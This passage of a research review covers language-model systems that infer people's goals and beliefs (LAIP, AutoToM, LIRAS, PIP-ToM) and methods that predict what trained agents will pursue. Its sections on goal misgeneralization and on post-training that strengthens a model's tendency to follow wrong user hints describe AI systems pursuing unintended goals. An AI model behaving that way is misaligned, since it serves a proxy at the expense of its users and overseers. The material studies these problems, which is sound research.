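In another version, the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway. LAIP gave the same hypothesis a probability of only 0.3%, so it was using what the agent saw as well as where the agent went.

A second experiment compared seven language models with a hand-written Bayesian model on ten routes. When code did the arithmetic, all seven models' answers correlated with the Bayesian model's, at 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the language models applied Bayes' rule themselves, the correlation was significant for only three. Without LAIP's steps, none of the correlations were significant. GPT-4o did about equally well with and without the code, so doing the arithmetic in code mainly helps weaker models. Breaking the problem into separate action probabilities seems to help stronger models too.

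The clearest comparison uses MMToM-QA's goal questions, because GPT-4 had no household training in either condition. The table shows percent accuracy on the text version.

| Goal questions | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4 in LAIP | BIP-ALM with fine-tuned GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has a true belief | 48.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 |
| Person has a false belief | 42.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 |
| Person's belief has changed | 2.7 | 80.4 | 30.7 |
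| Question includes future actions | 42.7 | 64.3 | 70.7 |
| All | 34.0 | 67.5 | 61.7 |

The structure doubled GPT-4's accuracy, mostly by fixing its failure on changed beliefs. It barely helped with false beliefs, where GPT-4 had to estimate what someone would do while mistaken about where things are.

LAIP can also handle actions that nobody listed in advance, by comparing a description of the observed action with actions the language model has suggested. In one example, Carol wants to know what food her coworker Alice likes. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes circumstances such as illness lead her to eat something else. LAIP gave the two correct hypotheses a combined probability of 37%. GPT-4o, when asked directly, gave them 5% and mostly concluded that Alice liked plain or comfort food. This is a single story, but it shows why the probability of an action has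 to depend on the situation, since someone who eats at the only restaurant in town may not like its food.

### AutoToM: choosing the variables

In BIP-ALM and LAIP, researchers decide in advance which variables the model of the agent contains. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. A language model extracts the states and actions from a story and proposes which mental variables matter, such as a goal, a belief or an observation. It then suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link the variables. Code combines the estimates into a probability for each answer.

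If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM revises the model to increase its utility:

U = −H(P(q|X)) − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer q given the observed facts X, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. AutoToM adds whichever variable raises the utility most. If no variable helps enough, it includes an earlier moment of the story.

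In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. AutoToM's first model gave "Noor believes it is oat milk" a probability of 0.5, which rose to 0.9 after a revision. The entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.33, so the revision was worthwhile if the total penalty for the added variables was less than 0.36.

The weakness of this rule is that it favors certainty even when the answer is wrong. A model that left out the fact that the coworker made the swap behind Noor's back could assign a very high probability to Noor believing the milk is almond milk, and the rule would not lead AutoToM to revise the model. The researchers acknowledge that the system sometimes misses a relevant mental variable.

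AutoToM still did well on five benchmarks, including MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM, which covers social interactions at home, and Hi-ToM, which covers nested beliefs such as what one person thinks another believes. With GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 82%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o asked directly. BIP-ALM, also running on GPT-4o, averaged 42% and scored only 15% on Hi-ToM, so a structure designed for household searches didn't work well on other kinds of questions.

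The best reasoning model in the comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaged 74%, 8 points below AutoToM. That gap came largely from MMToM-QA, where AutoToM scored 83% and Gemini 54%. On the other four benchmarks, AutoToM led by an average of 3 points, and Gemini was slightly ahead on two of them.

AutoToM can also make a weaker language model worse. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for AutoToM with two open models of about 8 billion parameters. On MuMA-ToM, one model's score fell from 48% to 38% and the other's from 48% to 30%. On MMToM-QA, both scores rose. LAIP, by contrast, helped small models throughout its restaurant test, perhaps because they received the hypotheses and variables ready-made and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

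Liao and colleagues also tested belief tracking directly. In 50 stories, a character sees an object in one place, and someone then moves it, either while the character is watching or out of the character's sight. GPT-4o always gave the object's location correctly but answered only 57% of the questions about the character's belief correctly. AutoToM with GPT-4o scored 57.5%. Its belief variable therefore helped little when the language model filled it with facts the character didn't know.

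The paper's own system, PIP-ToM, first removes events that the character couldn't have seen or heard, and it scored 98.5%. Without this filter, its accuracy on moves the character didn't see dropped from 99% to 22%, and every wrong answer gave the object's real location.

The strongest evidence that AutoToM's goals are useful comes from a simulated household, where a helper has to infer a person's goal and help them finish faster. AutoToM's goals gave a speedup of 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for goals from GPT-4o and 6.3% for goals chosen at random, with the same planner choosing the helper's actions each time. As in the scoring that Shah and colleagues used, the planner that used the inferred goal had played no part in inferring it. The test covered only 20 episodes, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models took more than a minute per step.

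### Keeping the planner and having a language model write the rules

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system in which a language model builds the planning model that a human modeler would otherwise write. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a description of the situation and writes the environment's rules in PDDL, a programming language for planning problems. It also lists what the agent might want and what the agent can see, and converts each picture into a symbolic state, one grid square at a time. A planner then computes the value of each action, and LIRAS uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each goal, assuming the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

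Editing a few sentences can therefore change the dynamics. In the main test, a player in a maze needs colored keys to get through locked doors and reach one of four gems. Normally, a key opens one door of its own color. Three variants use the same scenes with different rules: a door needs two keys, a key works any number of times, or a key opens only doors of another color.

In one scene, the player walks toward a blue key on the right. Under the usual rule, this suggests gem B, because someone who wanted one of the other gems would have taken a closer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the key on the right also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B are about equally likely. People's answers changed accordingly, as did LIRAS's, but the other models still rated B most likely.

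The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's. "No planner" is a version of LIRAS in which Gemini writes the same rules and states but then answers the question itself.

| Test | Gemini, asked directly | LIRAS, no planner | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys: usual rule | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Keys: two per door | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Keys: reusable | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
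| Keys: other color | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Keys: two players | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The version without a planner keeps the description of the scene and removes only the planner's computation, which is the kind of test the AGENT benchmark lacked. Accurate rules were of limited use to Gemini when it had to work out their consequences itself. With the planner, LIRAS agreed with people about as well under the new rules as under the usual one.

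The reasoning model o3 matched LIRAS on most of the tests involving keys without using a planner, but did worse with reusable keys and with the food trucks. It could work out the consequences of some unfamiliar rules but not others. All these scores measure agreement with people's judgments, not whether the inferred goal was right.

A modeler still has to state the new rules. In the first section's example of swapped buttons, LIRAS could write a new planning problem from the sentence "the buttons have traded places", but without that sentence it would fail as the inverse planner did. Ying and colleagues note that a modeler must even specify that agents can't walk through buildings. LIRAS also works only in grid worlds, and the researchers had to resample its programs until they ran.

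### What dropping the planner costs

The systems divide the work differently:

| System | Candidate goals | Variables | Action probabilities | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM, scalable Bayesian planner | From the question | Researchers | Fine-tuned or guided language model | Symbolic record of video and text |
| LAIP | Language model | Researchers | Language model | Text |
| AutoToM | Language model | Language model, from a fixed set | Language model | Facts extracted from text |
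| LIRAS | Language model | Language model | Planner | Rules written by a language model |

Dropping the planner makes a system much easier to apply. PDDL rules for Alice's lunches would be hard to write, and a language model can estimate what she would order without them. But its estimates may be wrong when the answer depends on a long chain of steps. In household planning tests by Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, smaller language models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, and only the 405-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. A planner can search through such a chain exactly if its rules are right.

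The planner may matter less in familiar scenes. In the food truck scenes, AutoToM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for LIRAS. This comparison is rough because AutoToM received captions, while LIRAS had to interpret the pictures. Ying and colleagues tried to run AutoToM on their own scenes, but the language models described the pictures too inaccurately for it to work. The tests with changed rules, which are the best evidence for keeping a planner, therefore lack a proper comparison with AutoToM.

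Most of these tests measure whether a system can infer what someone wants or believes after seeing them act. They give less evidence of whether it could predict the same person's behavior in another environment. The LIRAS tests with changed rules come closer to measuring this, since inferring a goal requires knowing what behavior each goal implies under the new rules, but the player's goal doesn't carry over from one maze to the next.

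### Do stronger models still need the structure?

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by the standards of late 2026, but training newer ones to reason at length isn't enough by itself for them to do all this without help. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. So did removing the multiple-choice options from Hi-ToM, which suggests that some of their errors came from the format of the questions.

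Newer models are much better at tracking beliefs. The 2026 LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a test that gives credit for a scenario only if the model answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4 scored 12 in 2023, while four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored above 60. People scored 87.5.

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues compared an older and a newer model, testing each one both by asking it directly and by using it inside PIP-ToM. The table gives accuracy in percent.

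| Questions | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o in PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4, asked directly | GPT-5.4 in PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 55.7 | 99.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 32.3 | 90.3 | 49.7 | 91.3 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 94.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | 95.5 |

The objection is largely right about beliefs. GPT-5.4 needs almost no help with MMToM-QA's belief questions, and the structure's benefit on Hi-ToM has shrunk from 45 points to 8.5. But on goal questions, GPT-5.4 does no better than guessing when asked directly, and the structure adds 42 points. This may be because belief questions mainly require tracking what someone has seen, while goal questions also require working out what a person with those beliefs would do for each possible goal, which the planner does in inverse planning.

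It is less clear that a general-purpose structure would help GPT-5.4 as much. PIP-ToM starts with scores from a Bayesian model and multiplies them by factors above 1 for evidence that supports an answer and below 1 for evidence against it. The researchers wrote the rules for what counts as evidence, and they adapted parts of the system to each benchmark. When they removed these adjustments from the GPT-4o version, its accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions fell from 90% to 70.5%, about the same as AutoToM's 69%. They didn't report GPT-5.4's performance in AutoToM, which would better test whether newer models still benefit from a structure not tailored to the questions.

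## Latent policy gradients: predicting what trained agents will pursue

Inverse planning and most of its learned alternatives infer an agent's goal from its behavior. If the agent is a trained network, its training history is also evidence about its goal, and that evidence is available before the agent acts in any new environment.

That history can mislead because of goal misgeneralization. An agent can earn high reward in training by pursuing a proxy that coincides with the intended goal, then competently pursue the proxy in a new environment where the two differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they generally went to the gem.

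One response to goal misgeneralization is to change the training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that, in its formal model, an agent that minimizes its largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward avoids the problem, although current training algorithms don't always find such an agent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead try to predict the result of a given training process. Their method, latent policy gradients, predicts which of two objects an agent will reach, using only a list of the objects the agent trained on.

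### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

The agents are neural networks with 4.8 million parameters. Each receives a picture of an 8 × 8 maze and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goal is one of 12 objects, which combine three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The walls change in every episode.

Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then produced another 96 agents by training copies of each agent on a second goal, which was always red or black. During training, the remaining 190 agents also encountered distractors, which are objects that earn no reward.

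The tests added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes for every pair. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

### One score per object

Nothing in training determines how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether a single score per object could explain them:

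P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is Boltzmann rationality applied to outcomes instead of actions. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted 24 scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The favored object had the higher score in 89.7% of held-out pairs, not counting near ties.

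Language models' preferences are less consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential accident victims. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single set of scores can produce this cycle, and in nearly all of the tests, noise around one ordering couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several orderings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering.

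The maze agents may have cycles too, since an accuracy of 89.7% doesn't rule them out. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, only 5.7% of triplets were inconsistent in this sense, but these were concentrated on particular cities such as Denver. Brown and Young don't report whether their scores' errors follow a similar pattern.

### What the agents learned to pursue

The scores show which features of a training goal an agent went on to pursue. Shape usually mattered more than color, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly favored diamonds.

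Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

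Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food. The red-diamond agent already goes to red things, so it has little need to learn about crosses.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Latent policy gradients replace the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent values, w, one for each color and shape. These values are the method's goal variable. The prediction takes four steps:

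1. Describe each object by a list of ten features, φ, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere.
2. Compute the object's value, v = φ·Sw. The saliency matrix S determines how strongly agents learn about each feature and how learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert the values into probabilities. The agent reaches object a rather than b with probability e^(v_a)/(e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
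4. To find w, simulate each training stage in turn. Starting from the values left by the previous stage, take 100 small steps in the direction that most increases J = P + τh(P).

P is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is 0.5. The entropy term stops the goal's value from rising beyond 1/τ. Without it, training would keep pushing P toward 1.

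Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights in the direction that increases its expected reward. The simulation adjusts ten numbers in the same way, and it contains no maze or walls. Brown and Young fit S, τ and a common starting value to the observed choices. Together these make up 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents.

### Two goals in succession

For training without distractors, a formula gives the approximate result of a whole stage:

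w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ describes the training goal, and v is the goal's value before the stage begins. This is a projection that moves w the shortest distance needed to bring the goal's value to 1/τ.

Suppose τ is 0.5, so each goal's value rises to 2. Let S be the identity matrix, which treats all features alike, and start with all values at 0. Only red, diamond and cross matter here, so we can write w as three numbers in that order.

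- The agent first trains on a red diamond, φ = (1, 1, 0). Its value is 0 and ‖φ‖² is 2, so the formula adds (2 − 0)/2 = 1 times φ. The result is w = (1, 1, 0).
- The agent then trains on a red cross, φ = (1, 0, 1). This object already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the formula adds only (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 times φ. The result is w = (1.5, 1, 0.5).

Training on the red cross alone would have given (1, 0, 1). The earlier stage therefore halved what the agent learned about crosses and strengthened the value of red, while the value of diamonds persisted. For this agent, a blue diamond has a value of 1 and a blue cross has a value of 0.5. If it has to choose between them, the model predicts that it will reach the diamond 51% of the time and the cross 31%, although it trained on a cross most recently. If the stages were reversed, the model would predict that the agent reaches the cross more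 often than the diamond.

The saliency matrix S explains why an agent trained on a red cross learns to value crosses more than red. If the entry for crosses in S is 2 instead of 1, training on a red cross from scratch gives red a value of 0.4 and cross a value of 1.6. Doubling the entry makes crosses four times as valuable as red because the entry applies twice, once when the simulation learns w and again when it converts w into an object's value.

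In the fitted matrix, cross is the strongest feature and black is the weakest. The walls are also black, which may make black a poor cue for finding the goal. Entries off the diagonal capture effects between features. For example, training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

### How well it predicts

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler and more complicated versions. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, where lower is better. The last two columns show how well each version predicted outcomes for a kind of training absent from the data used to fit it.

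| Version | All agents | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no effects between features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
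| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

When the researchers fitted feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, the loss was 0.125, the lowest possible for a model that adds up feature values. The 57 shared parameters achieve 89% of that fit's improvement over equal probabilities, without using the agent's own behavior.

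The model identified the favored object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers left out episodes where the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is probably the better comparison with the 89.7% for scores fitted to each agent's choices. This comparison suggests that training history predicts most of an agent's preferences, but not some that could be inferred from a sample of its behavior.

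The model also transferred well to new kinds of training. It had almost the same loss on agents trained with distractors whether or not such agents were in the fitting data. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents was harder, but the loss was still about half that of a baseline assigning equal probabilities.

Ignoring the order of stages makes little difference in the first two columns. Brown and Young conclude that order effects exist but account for little of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture them. There may be another reason. Under the formula, if two goals share no features and S has no effects between features, training on one doesn't change the value of the other, so order can't matter. Half of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had two goals with no shared features.

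Even when goals share a feature, the difference between training on them in sequence and optimizing them at once can be small. In the example with the red diamond and red cross, training in sequence gives w = (1.5, 1, 0.5), while optimizing both goals at once would give w = (1.33, 0.67, 0.67).

The transfer from one stage to two is a better test of whether order matters. A single stage has no order, so both versions should learn the same parameters from it and differ only in how they combine two stages. Keeping the order lowers the loss from 0.202 to 0.185, while using only the last stage raises it to 0.264. Including the first goal therefore matters much more than keeping the order.

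### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

Latent policy gradients need no planner because they predict which object an agent reaches, not how it gets there. The agent's own network finds the route, and the predictor only has to assume that it can. ToMnet also predicted which object an agent would consume, but it had to predict the agent's next action as well.

This is a reasonable assumption because the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation. Latent policy gradients address only goal misgeneralization. In a much larger maze, an agent might get lost on the way to an object it values highly, but the model would still predict that it usually arrives.

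The model also relies on averaging over layouts, because it has no input for distance and makes the same prediction for every maze. In 100 random mazes, sometimes one object is closer and sometimes the other, so differences in distance largely cancel out.

This would fail if one object consistently took more steps to reach. Suppose the blue diamond in the earlier example is always ten steps farther away than the blue cross. In training, the penalty for ten steps equaled the reward for reaching a goal. A planner with these rewards would account for the extra steps, but latent policy gradients would still favor the diamond by 51% to 31%. The cost-reward trials in AGENT test this kind of choice, but Brown and Young's experiments do not.

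Distance does affect which goals some trained agents pursue. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had always found cheese near the top right corner during training. In about 5,000 new mazes, it had to choose between the cheese and that corner. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with one fixed score for each destination. Using three measures of distance raised the accuracy to 82.4%.

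Adding a planner might not fully solve this problem. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. The agent seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks, which a planner that counts only steps would miss.

### Limits of the maze experiments

Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Networks of this type tend to rely on shape more than color when they classify images, so the fitted saliencies may not apply to other architectures.

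The method also requires a list of relevant features in advance. Every evaluation uses the same 24 objects as the fitting data, so the tests hold out training histories but not objects. No agent saw a circle in training, and the model can predict how an agent will respond to one only because it has data on how other agents responded. It can't make predictions for an object outside the 24, such as a purple star.

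Adding an agent's values for color and shape is another simplification. When Brown and Young instead gave each agent a separate score for every object, the loss fell from 0.125 to 0.092, so some agents seem to value particular combinations of color and shape. The ten latent values can predict choices without describing what an agent wants, just as the reward maps predicted well but were useless to another planner.

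Another difficulty is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes and found that the seed alone could reverse a preference. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line on a black background and then had to choose between a red line and a green one. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent could learn to detect the line through either. Some agents preferred red, about as many preferred green, and many had no strong preference.

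A method that uses only training history has to make the same prediction for all 100 agents, so at best it could predict how their preferences are distributed. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for using one seed each, and the good fit suggests that seeds don't overwhelm the effect of training in their mazes. Training several agents on each history would show how much of the remaining error is unpredictable.

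### Predicting language models from a few latent values

Researchers have also begun to predict language models' choices from a few latent values, but they mostly infer these values from behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses four preference parameters for a player's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Five more parameters describe imperfect decision-making, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the last move.

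Unlike Brown and Young, they predict individual moves, in games of up to five rounds, so their model includes a hand-specified planner that computes each move's value from the game's rules.

Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three language models, each playing under various instructions about what to value. They then used the same fitted parameters, unchanged, to predict play in a different game. The predictions were generally at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner that knew the preferences in the instructions. This is good evidence that the parameters transfer to new rules, although all three games had the same kinds of outcomes and the planner knew the partner's strategy.

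Preferences measured outside the games transferred less well. In one-shot choice tasks without special instructions, the language models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. A preference that looks stable in simple choices may therefore predict behavior poorly when objectives conflict.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a single latent value to represent a belief instead of a goal. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They used some of a model's answers to infer how likely it seemed to think an event was, then used that estimate to predict its other answers.

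For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate when decisions were framed in new ways or came from new domains, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The relationship between a belief and a decision transfers to new cases, but the researchers must infer the belief again each time. The decisions are also simple enough that a threshold can replace a planner, since the model should accept a bet if it assigns the event a high enough probability.

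Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, come closer to Brown and Young's question by studying how training changes traits that the reward doesn't target. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be scored from a model's answers, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is an answer's trait score and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's wrong hint, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

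The researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with hints, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model. But calculating ω requires the model from after the training step, so the equation can account for a change in behavior but can't predict it from the training plan alone.
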